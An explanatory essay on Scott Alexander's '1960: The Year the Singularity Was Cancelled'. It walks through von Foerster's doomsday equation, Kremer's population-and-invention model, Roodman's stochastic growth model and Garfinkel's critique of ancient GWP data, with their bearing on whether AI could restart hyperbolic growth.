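# Scott Alexander's "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled" and the hyperbolic-growth case for AI

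## What the essay argues

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, published *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 22 April 2019. He argues that world economic growth accelerated for thousands of years because a larger population produced more inventions, which in turn fed more people. The acceleration stopped around 1960, which he attributes to smaller families, and he argues that artificial intelligence might restart it. In a note at the top, Alexander labels the essay "very speculative", especially its third and fourth parts. He also credits most of the good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and takes responsibility for any errors.

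Alexander's title plays on two meanings of "singularity", since the essay is about a curve that stopped heading for infinity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula gives an infinite value. Writers on technology borrowed the word for a future moment when progress becomes so fast that life after it would be hard to recognise.

### Growth that speeds up

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimates it at $74 trillion for 2019, in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double at its current pace, was therefore about nineteen years.

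Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and it does so whether it is tiny or enormous. It gets very large but never infinite. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate itself rises with size. One way to write both cases is

growth rate = s × size^B

where s sets the overall pace and B, the scale exponent, says how strongly growth rises with size. If B is 0, size drops out of the formula and growth is exponential. If B is anything above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

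Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time, even though that takes infinitely many doublings. Alexander shows how this could happen with a toy example in which the world has 100 million people in AD 1, the first doubling takes 1,000 years, and every later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Year (AD) | Population | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 1,000 years |
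| 1000 | 200 million | 500 years |
| 1500 | 400 million | 250 years |
| 1750 | 800 million | 125 years |
| 1875 | 1,600 million | 62.5 years |

The waiting times for successive doublings are 1,000 years, 500, 250, 125 and so on. Their total approaches 2,000 years without passing it, because each doubling covers half of the remaining gap. The total is 1,000 years short after the first doubling, 500 after the second and 250 after the third. Any number of doublings therefore fits in before about AD 2000, when the process ends. After ten doublings, about two years remain and the population is more than 100 billion. If every doubling had taken 1,000 years, the population in AD 2000 would have been only 400 million.

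A smooth curve through the same points gives the population as 200 billion divided by the number of years left before AD 2000. In 1875, with 125 years left, that gives 1.6 billion. The growth rate on this curve is one divided by the years left, so it doubles whenever the population doubles. This is the case B = 1 in the formula above.

### People, inventions and food

The toy example simplifies a real calculation. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to historical population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that curve, the population's doubling time falls from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist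 Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive.

In Part I of the essay, Alexander uses three imagined worlds to explain why population would follow such a curve. The first is a Garden of Eden with unlimited resources, where the population doubles every generation. Two people become 18 quintillion by the 64th generation, after about 1,500 years. The second is an island with enough coconuts for 100 people, where anyone beyond the hundredth starves and the population never grows. Real populations followed neither pattern. In the third world, the islanders can invent things. A better way of growing coconut trees doubles the harvest, so the island can support 200 people, and if they learn to fish, it may support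 thousands.

The islanders become more numerous but no richer. Economists call this a Malthusian regime, after Thomas Malthus. Extra people absorb any extra output, so income per person stays near subsistence. On Roodman's account, most of humanity lived barely above that level until about 1800. In such a world, population grows as fast as productivity. Alexander's essay, crediting von Foerster, argues that productivity grows because each person has some small chance of making a discovery. A larger generation makes more discoveries, which support a still larger generation, so growth speeds up. World population hardly rose between 2000 BC and 1000 BC, but it doubled between 1910 and 1960.

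Alexander gives two reasons why the curve did not reach infinity. The first is a biological limit on how fast a population can grow, even in ideal conditions. The second is the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as societies grow richer. In the twentieth century, parents began having fewer children than they could afford to feed, which Alexander describes as a break with all previous history. Concerns such as college fees and maternity leave led them to stop at two or three. Alexander dates population's departure from the hyperbolic path to 1961, the year after von Foerster's paper.

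### Output on the same path

In Part II Alexander turns from population to economic output, since few people expected the population to become infinite. His main evidence is a graph of doubling times for gross world product (GWP). The vertical axis shows how long the world economy took to double from a given date, and the horizontal axis shows how many years before 2020 that date was. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal steps along an axis represent equal multiples.

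The toy world shows what to look for on such a graph. There the doubling time is always half the time left before the end date, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. Alexander sees a near-perfect straight line in the real data too, and it points at the early twenty-first century. An ancient Egyptian with modern methods, drawing the graph from the data of the day, would have predicted infinite output at about that time. So would a Roman, or a Victorian. The predicted date moved by a century or two and never by more. (Alexander calls the choice of 2020 arbitrary, and says that a graph with the size of the economy on the horizontal axis shows a similar pattern.)

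AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, did a comparable extrapolation in *Historical economic growth trends*. Growth between AD 1 and 500 implies infinite output somewhere between 1700 and 2000. Growth between 500 and 1000 implies a date around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies a date late in the twentieth century.

For most of history, GWP figures are population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person. The economist Bradford DeLong built a widely used series this way, using largely Malthusian values for income, as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014) explains. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC, for example, is $1.6 billion, or 4 million people at $400 each.

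By Alexander's reading, doubling times stopped falling around 1960. The economy kept growing, but at a steady rate, which the essay gives as 2% a year. Total output has grown faster than that (Roodman's figures for 2000 and 2019 imply nearly 4% a year), but the argument depends on the rate no longer rising. Output that grows at a steady rate never reaches infinity, which is why the title calls the singularity cancelled. Alexander contrasts this with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) about the same general tendency of everything to get faster, and took the infinity at the end of it seriously.

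Alexander proposes that the cause is the one already found in Part I. Output depends on how many people there are and how productive they are. Productivity depends on technology, which depends on how many people there are to invent it. Population therefore affects output both directly and through technology, and when population stopped accelerating, output did too. Income per person should show the same break, since it also rises with technology. Alexander includes a graph that shows this break, but he calls the graph "really sketchy" because incomes before 1650 rose and fell with no lasting gain, and the graph includes only the rises.

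Alexander acknowledges that population and technology match only loosely. Most inventions come from a few advanced countries, where population levelled off earlier than in the world as a whole. A growing share of people work as researchers, which speeds up technological progress, but the easy discoveries are running out, which slows it. He expects the pattern to hold only at the scale of orders of magnitude. If it does, technology and the economy in the advanced countries, where population is stagnant, should stagnate too, at least compared with earlier eras.

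### Where the Industrial Revolution went

Part III of the Slate Star Codex essay presents Christiano's argument that the Industrial Revolution need not have been a change of regime. The usual picture, in which output grows slowly for millennia and then shoots upward in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, suggests such a change, but a hyperbola has the same shape and follows a single equation with no break. In a plot of doubling times, the Industrial Revolution doesn't stand out from the trend. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* found much the same in what it called a very crude analysis: the period appears almost perfectly on trend when doubling time is plotted against gross world product.

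Something did change, since people in rich countries are no longer near subsistence. On Christiano's view, growth in output used to lead to a larger population and later led to higher incomes instead.

The reason is that population can grow only so fast. Income per person grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of population. Suppose, for illustration, that a population with plenty to eat can grow by at most 2% a year. If technology raises output by 0.5% a year, population can grow just as fast, and income per person stays flat. If technology raises output by 3% a year, population can't keep up, and income per person rises by at least 1% a year. On a hyperbolic path, output growth keeps rising, so it must eventually exceed the population limit, even without a special event to cause it.

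Alexander places the start of this escape in England around 1650. Northern Europeans had already lived above subsistence for some time, but he treats that as a false start. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed so many people that the survivors took over their land and grew richer. Malthusian theory predicts that the population should then recover and incomes fall back, as happened in southern Europe. In the north, people married late and had fewer children, and plague kept returning, in 1361, 1369, 1375 and on to 1665. British population fell and incomes rose from about 1350 to 1450, then population recovered and incomes fell over the next century. This was still the Malthusian pattern, with plague holding the population down. English population and income rose together only after 1650.

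Alexander mentions the standard explanations for why this happened where it did, including labour-saving machinery, the riches of America and the Protestant work ethic. He finds them all plausible but asks how they fit with the claim that total output never left its growth path.

Alexander also has doubts about this part, and concedes that it rests on eyeballing heavily transformed graphs and dismissing a lot of outliers. The British data show the pattern less clearly than the world data, and roughly fit a hyperbola only from about 1650 to 1850, between the end of the plagues and the start of the demographic transition.

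### Tractors and researchers

In Part IV, Alexander explains why machines did not replace people as the engine of growth. A tractor does the work of many farmhands, so building tractors is in one respect like raising the population, and much quicker. But some of the extra people in the old system also had ideas, and "tractors can't invent things." Once societies put their surplus into machines instead of children, output kept growing, but the supply of inventors no longer accelerated with it. In the old system, money bought food, food raised the population, and a larger population supplied more researchers. Today money can send more people to college, but that does not create the same feedback loop.

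AI might restore the feedback loop. If money can buy AI systems that do research, then faster growth pays for more AI researchers, who produce faster growth. The systems need not be much smarter than people, because the sheer number of researchers drove the original loop and could do so again. Alexander adds that the computing power available for research must rise with the money available to buy it. He also says that some other bottleneck would presumably stop the process short of infinity, though perhaps not before things became "very strange".

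The blog's readers immediately discussed how much human work such research could still require. One commenter, broblawsky, pointed out that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it did research by itself. Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough for hyperbolic growth, which requires being able to speed up research "arbitrarily by throwing money at it". If one AI doubles a researcher's progress, adding a second does not triple it. On this view, the number of human researchers would still determine the pace of research.

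Another reader in the same Slate Star Codex thread, HALtheWise, thought it made no difference whether AI helps researchers or replaces them. Farming still needs farmers, but machinery has cut the number needed per tonne of food so far that food output no longer depends much on how many there are. The same could happen in research if further research keeps cutting the human labour needed for each result. The disagreement is over whether there is a limit to how much AI can help researchers. If there is, only AI that replaces them will restart the loop.

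### The claims the conclusion needs

The essay runs these steps together, but its conclusion that AI could put hyperbolic growth "back on" depends on four separate claims.

1. **There was a trend.** Over thousands of years, world output grew at a rate that rose with its size, closely enough to one curve that the curve says something about how growth works.
2. **Population drove it.** More people produced more inventions, inventions supported more people, and this loop was the main reason for the acceleration.
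3. **Smaller families broke it.** The acceleration ended around 1960 because population stopped responding to extra output as it once had.
4. **AI can stand in for the missing researchers.** Money can buy additional AI research in the way that food once produced additional people, without a fixed supply of humans holding it back.

The argument in Part III about the Industrial Revolution supports the claim about the trend. If growth jumped to a new level around 1800 for separate reasons, then history is not one curve, and there is less reason to expect a return to it. The claim about AI depends least on the other three. Machines that do research could speed up growth even if ancient GWP figures turned out to be worthless, but they would then be starting a new trend, and the historical record would be no evidence that it would happen. The middle two claims connect that record to the forecast.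 Someone could accept that the trend existed and ended in 1960 but blame something other than family size, such as good ideas becoming harder to find. More researchers, human or artificial, would then have to overcome that obstacle as well.

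## How population could drive growth, and when the trend broke

The case that population drove the acceleration begins with von Foerster's calculation, which he published in *Science* in November 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, covering the period from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed merely to repeat another. The curve that fitted best was

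N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Since 0.99 is so close to 1, this amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left before late 2026. The curve typically misses the estimates by about 7%. The scale exponent B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population.

The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his day to predict the end date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The equation is less accurate for the distant past. It puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, which the authors point out is long before the universe began.

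They explain the curve by cooperation. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. But people can communicate and form coalitions. If people do this well enough, they argue, humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature, and plays better as it grows. They therefore tried an equation in which the growth rate rises with population, and it fitted the data.

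Unlike this mechanism, Alexander's version depends on individual inventors. That makes it closer to a later model by the economist Michael Kremer, whom Alexander doesn't name in the essay.

### Kremer's model

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A better plough takes the same effort to invent whether a hundred farmers use it or a million. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a world with twice as many people produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had already argued that more people means more potential inventors, and Kremer combined this argument with Malthus's theory of population.

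In the simplest version of the model, output depends on technology, people and land:

output = A × p^α × land^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so it can be set to 1. Doubling the population on the same land less than doubles output, so income per person falls.

Population then adjusts until income returns to subsistence, as in any Malthusian regime. The simple model treats this adjustment as instantaneous, so each level of technology supports exactly one population size. If land's share, 1 − α, is one third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 3% larger population reduces income per person by about 1%. A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

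The last assumption is about invention. If each person's research productivity is g, then

growth rate of technology = g × p

and combining this with the previous step gives

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

Everything on the right-hand side except p is constant, so the growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, which is almost exactly von Foerster's curve. If technology had improved at a fixed rate regardless of population size, population would have grown exponentially.

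The model assumes that a given number of people always improves technology by the same percentage, however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones proposed a less restrictive form:

growth rate of technology = g × p / A^(1−φ)

When φ is 1, this is the same as before. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in technology takes more effort. Kremer shows that population growth can still be hyperbolic even then. If φ is 0, meaning each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, population growth is proportional to about p^(2/3). With land's share at one third, B stays above 0 as long as φ is above −2. Discoveries can therefore get considerably harder without ending the acceleration, provided population keeps responding to output.

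Kremer finds that a model in which technology accelerates regardless of the number of people, and population just follows, could produce the same population history if φ were about 4. But a doubling of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and its growth rate did not rise eightfold. The model could fit only if φ was about 4 until recently and then fell below 1, which Kremer thinks is less plausible than a model in which research needs people.

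### The evidence for the model

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990 by comparing each period's population growth rate with the population at its start. The population estimates for the early periods are very rough. In the simplest regression, each additional billion people goes with an annual growth rate 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted growth rate at zero population is almost exactly zero, as the model predicts. Under steady exponential growth, the growth rate would not have depended on population. Three other sets of population estimates also show growth rising with population.

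The relationship also held before the Industrial Revolution. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. When Kremer estimated the exponent B from the data, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the end date and how heavily he weighted longer periods. These estimates are all well above 0, but they vary too much to confirm that B is exactly 1.

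Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that Kremer's statistical method adds a separate random error to each period. But when growth feeds on itself, a plague or a lucky invention also changes the growth that follows. The method may therefore understate how far history could have strayed from the curve.

More fundamentally, a regression of this kind can't establish causation, because anything else that sped up alongside population would produce a similar result. Kremer looked for better evidence in regions that had no contact with one another. When the ice sheets melted after about 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors, and their technology should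 have advanced faster.

| Region | Land area (km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

Around 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population made no difference, the chance of the four regions still inhabited falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island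 included.

This is suggestive, but those odds rest on the assumption that land area matters only through the number of inventors. A larger landmass also has more species to domesticate and a wider range of climates, which could produce the same order. The model also fits the sizes of the gaps less well than their order. It reaches the Old World's actual density only if population's effect on growth is more than six times as strong as in the simplest regression. Even then it predicts only 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, against an estimated 0.36. Kremer attributes part of the mismatch to uncertain starting populations and differences in land, but concedes that the simple equations may also be at fault.

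Modern countries are a poor test of whether population drives growth, because ideas spread across borders. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people. Kremer attributes this to Belgium's education and institutions, which let it use technology that other countries invented.

### When population left the curve

Population growth cannot slow down in the simple model, so Kremer's fuller version makes it depend on income. Population shrinks when people are very poor and grows faster as they become better off. Beyond a certain income, population growth slows, partly because when wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time on children.

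In this model, technology improves slowly early in history and population almost keeps up, so income per person hardly rises. As population grows, technology improves faster, and income has to be higher for population growth to keep pace. Eventually population can't grow fast enough at any level of income. Income per person then rises quickly and passes the point at which families start to shrink, so population growth falls. The acceleration itself causes this slowdown, without any separate change in what parents want.

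In Alexander's essay, technology and output stop accelerating at about the same time as population, but in Kremer's model technology probably keeps accelerating for a while. If φ is 1, technology's growth depends on the number of people, which is still rising. If φ is below 1, the earlier population boom has delayed effects. Slower population growth slows workforce growth within a generation, but it could take much longer to affect invention.

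Alexander also treats 1960 as the last year in which von Foerster's equation held. The table compares the equation's predictions with recorded population, in billions. The recorded figures for 1960 and 1990 are from Kremer, who took them from the United Nations and the US Census Bureau. The later figures are UN estimates, and the one for 2024 is taken from Crooked Timber's *Occasional Paper* (2024).

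| Year | Equation | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

Population was still above the curve thirty years after the trend supposedly broke. The publication list of the cybernetics scholar Stuart Umpleby includes a 1987 piece in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms finds that population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

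The growth rate fell behind the equation before the population did. Under the equation, population should have grown by an average of 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. Kremer's figures for those decades are 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%, so growth peaked in the 1960s and had clearly fallen behind the curve by the 1980s. But the recorded population was 8% above the curve in 1960 and about 13% above it in 1970, and the curve took more than twenty years to catch up. The 1960 in Alexander's title is therefore roughly right for the peak in population growth, but more than thirty years too early for the failure of the equation.

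As in Alexander's toy example, the doubling time on this curve is about half the time remaining, so it was about 34 years in 1960. The authors' general formula gives a coefficient of about 0.50 times the years left, but they mistakenly printed 0.445. (Shendruk's figure of about 30 years for 1960 matches the printed coefficient.) The recorded population took nearly 40 years to double from its 1960 level. On the curve, the next doubling should have taken only about 17 years, but it has not happened.

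Kremer's tests for a break were inconclusive. He found little evidence of one in 1970 when he gave more weight to longer periods, but he found one in 1960 when he used no weighting. His data end in 1990, so very few observations come after the peak. He still considered the slowdown different in kind from earlier ones, because it was caused by rising income rather than war or disease.

The slowdown is obvious in hindsight. Roodman cites UN figures showing that average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. According to an analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), the world is now probably below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation just replaces itself. Population can keep growing for decades after that because so many people are still young. The UN's best guess, according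 to Crooked Timber, is that population will peak at about 10.4 billion around 2080.

Changing the equation's parameters can delay its failure but can't explain it. The interactive model in *End of the world in 2026?* fits reasonably well with an end date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. The precise date was therefore less certain than the close historical fit suggested.

*Science* returned to the equation shortly before 13 November 2026, with a retrospective by Javier Birchenall titled *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reports that Birchenall credits the model's innovation and early successes and describes its failure. Rocha, who discussed the doomsday paper with von Foerster, objects that it was never a sincere forecast. Von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth before finite resources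 forced them to.

The original paper supports Rocha on this point. Its last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population steady, and calculates that this would require families of just over two children. Joel Cohen also told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, although the authors did foresee smaller families as a remedy. They expected these to be extraordinarily difficult to bring about, but birth rates later fell in much of the world without a peoplo-stat.

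### Steady growth in the United States

Population growth clearly slowed after the 1960s, but this may not be why economic growth stopped accelerating. Roodman points out that US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Incomes rose almost thirtyfold over those two centuries, with no lasting change of pace around 1960 or at any other time.

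Neither version of Kremer's research equation predicts this when applied to the United States alone. If φ is 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, so growth should have sped up as the population rose. If φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of population, so a fourfold fall in population growth should eventually lead to a fourfold fall in technology growth.

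One reply is that Americans also use ideas from abroad, so the relevant population is much larger than that of the United States. For the same reason, we can learn little from recent work on local birth rates about what happens when the whole world has fewer children, because a town with few children can still use inventions from everywhere else. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) describes a comparison of birth rates and later output per worker across US commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, from 1950 to 2020. According to Straus's summary in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, an interview with one of the researchers, the comparison found that lower birth rates had not reduced GDP.

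The difficulty remains with world population, because US income per person grew steadily while world population growth sped up and then slowed. By Kremer's figures, world population grew by about 0.6% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century and 2.0% in the 1960s. The rate has since fallen to about 1%. Delays between population growth and invention could smooth out some of the difference, but the rise alone lasted more than a century.

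Alexander replies that more people became researchers while discoveries became harder, which can reconcile the figures. Technology depends on the number of researchers, which can grow quickly even if population doesn't. Harder discoveries would then explain why the extra researchers didn't make growth accelerate. But for growth to stay so steady, the two effects must have roughly cancelled out for a very long time, and the essay doesn't explain why they should.

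The share of people who are researchers also can't rise forever. Suppose steady income growth requires the number of researchers to grow by 2.9% a year, as the US population did in the 1820s. If population grows by only 0.7%, the share must rise by about 2.2% a year. A share that starts at 1% reaches about 9% after a century and 78% after two. Income growth would have to slow long before then. This fits Alexander's expectation of stagnation, but the slowdown would come well after 1960.

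The reply also weakens the essay's explanation of the break. If rich societies kept adding researchers after families became smaller, economic output still led to more invention, but through universities and laboratories instead of larger families. In that case, smaller families can't be the whole reason growth stopped accelerating. The increasing difficulty of discovery must also have contributed, and it has no particular connection to 1960.

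## Whether economic history shows hyperbolic growth

### The dispute over the graph

The shape of Alexander's graph of doubling times depends partly on how he drew it. He counts years back from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the last few decades. The 50 years from 1960 to 2010 take up nearly two-thirds as much of the axis as the 960 years before them. If the count ran back from 2100 instead, they would take up only about a fifth as much.

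A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where the essay also appeared, redrew the graph with 2050 and then 2100 as the end date. The recent points bunched together, and a straight line passed nearly through them. A hyperbola that ends later predicts longer doubling times in the late twentieth century, so part of the apparent break in 1960 comes from choosing 2020 as the end date. The commenter also noticed that the graph omitted some points, including those around AD 1 and in the 1100s and 1200s, and every period in which output fell. A shrinking economy has no doubling time to plot, but leaving out the declines makes growth look smoother than it was.

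Alexander replied that the pattern also appears in a graph by Christiano, which has the logarithm of GDP on the horizontal axis and so needs no end date. On such a graph, exponential growth gives a flat line and hyperbolic growth gives a line that slopes downward, more steeply the larger B is. The economist Robin Hanson had already avoided an arbitrary date in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) by plotting growth rates against output, and he remarked that the result looks noisier. Christiano's graph answers the objection about 2020 but not the one about missing declines, and changing the axis doesn't make the ancient figures more reliable.

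### Roodman's model

Fitting a line by eye also gives no idea of how far history could have strayed from the curve by chance. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a model to measure this. He wrote it up in June 2020 and posted the full paper as a preprint in May 2026. In simplified form, the model is

growth rate = s × size^B + δ + random shock

The first term comes from Alexander's argument. The constant δ allows for steady growth or decay that doesn't depend on size. The shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Their effects carry over into later growth, so early luck can bring the takeoff forward. In one of the twenty simulated histories that Roodman plots, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000.

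Roodman fitted the model to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019 and found a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by a little under half. This B is lower than the value of about 1 that von Foerster and Kremer found for population, but growth is still hyperbolic. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In simulations starting from 2019, the median explosion date is 2047, and the chance that output never explodes is about 10^-69.

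That tiny probability applies only if the equation is correct. It measures how strongly the equation leads to infinity, so it is almost no help in estimating how likely an explosion is in the real world.

The estimate of B holds up fairly well when the data change. Roodman scaled the ancient figures down and then up, adjusting the older and less certain ones more, and B moved only between 0.49 and 0.62. The projected date of the explosion is less stable. When he stopped the same series in 2000, the median date was 2031, so another nineteen years of data delayed it by sixteen years. With DeLong's GWP series, also stopped in 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed. A smooth curve with a B of 0.55 that explodes in 2047 would require average growth of nearly 8% a year from 2019 to 2026, which is about twice the pace of the previous two decades and far above actual growth.

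Roodman also checked whether each new observation was surprising, given the ones before it. For example, he fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of predictions from earlier data, while the observations since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the percentiles should be scattered evenly, without long runs of high or low values. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This counts against Christiano's argument in the essay that the Industrial Revolution was part of the curve. The low observations since 1990 support Alexander's claim that growth later fell below the trend, though they don't show that smaller families were the reason.

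The model does worse over longer periods. When Roodman used data going back a million years, it gave humanity a 98% chance of never taking off. He prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because the earlier figures are speculative and partly because language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. This is reasonable, but it implies that at least one change in human history was too large for a single equation to describe.

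### Why Roodman does not forecast infinity

Roodman thinks we can learn something about economies from the infinity, even though it can't literally happen. To explain why, he uses a model with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. Suppose there is one unit of each, and together they produce one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles each input to two units. Twice as much labour, capital and skill doubles output, and twice as much technology doubles it again, to four units. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so over the next generation each input grows by four units, from two to six. Output rises to 36, a ninefold increase, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

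The standard growth model, which the economists Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, avoids this by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output. Roodman argues that the model therefore assumes steady growth rather than explaining it. Once every input depends on output, growth almost never settles at a steady rate. The economy can also shrink if wear and tear exceeds reinvestment. Roodman ran two simulations whose starting stocks of capital, skills and technology differed by about 0.3%, and one economy exploded while the other decayed.

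Real economic output can't become infinite, because inventions take time to spread and production needs energy and materials. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up to his model, output shot upward and then collapsed to zero. This shows that an accelerating model need not end in infinity, though he doesn't consider the result a realistic forecast, partly because people would change their behaviour as resources ran short. He takes the original model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge, collapse or do some of each. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another surge if the long-run pattern continues.

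### Garfinkel's case against the trend

All of this assumes that the ancient figures contain useful information about growth. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, investigated where those figures come from. He was testing the hypothesis that, from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy, and he cites Alexander's essay as a particularly clear summary of it. He found very little evidence for the hypothesis.

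As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all trace back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Other series offer little independent support. Kremer took most of his figures before 1920 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones defended their early figures by writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that the economist Angus Maddison, whose estimates of GWP are the most widely used, also relied heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500. Roodman used both the atlas and Maddison's estimates.

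Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence that doesn't depend on these books. Archaeologists can radiocarbon-date charcoal and human remains from a region and use the number of finds from each period as a rough guide to population. Most of the resulting graphs show a short, steep rise, which researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming, followed by a long period of little growth or even decline. Growth in the millennia containing those rises was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. A steadily rising growth rate would not produce this pattern. But Garfinkel worked from published graphs and did no statistical analysis of this evidence, and he thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that it is almost completely uninformative. Christiano trusts it even less, because changes in how people live also affect what they leave behind.

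Garfinkel estimated the exponent B from the standard population figures up to 1700. The confidence interval, about −0.2 to 0.5, includes 0, which would mean exponential growth, and excludes 1, the value in Kremer's simple model.

He stopped in 1700 because later data can't distinguish a long acceleration from a single jump. If an economy didn't grow at all until 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year, a regression on its whole history would still give a B above 0. When Garfinkel added later observations one by one, B didn't become clearly positive until about 1750. (Giving more weight to longer periods makes B clearly positive much earlier, but this depends mainly on the one observation for 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.)

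Garfinkel leans towards what he calls the phase-transition view, in which growth rose in a few separate jumps, including the Industrial Revolution, as societies overcame some barrier or passed some tipping point. He says most prominent economic historians think of the Industrial Revolution this way. In the historian Robert Allen's version, expanding trade raised wages in England, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Growth then became self-sustaining and spread to other countries.

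This account also explains why the change began in such a small part of the world. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain but made little technological progress in the same period, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that more people means more inventions. Differences between modern countries also suggest that barriers can matter more than population size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, a gap that population can't explain.

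### The replies

Roodman's main objection is that Garfinkel tested too narrow a claim, that B equals 1, when any B above 0 is enough for hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel accepted this as "a completely valid criticism". Garfinkel's interval rules out Kremer's value of 1, but Roodman's own model, fitted to population, gave a B of about 0.5, right at the top of the interval. The early data therefore fit exponential growth but can't clearly exclude Roodman's slower kind of hyperbolic growth.

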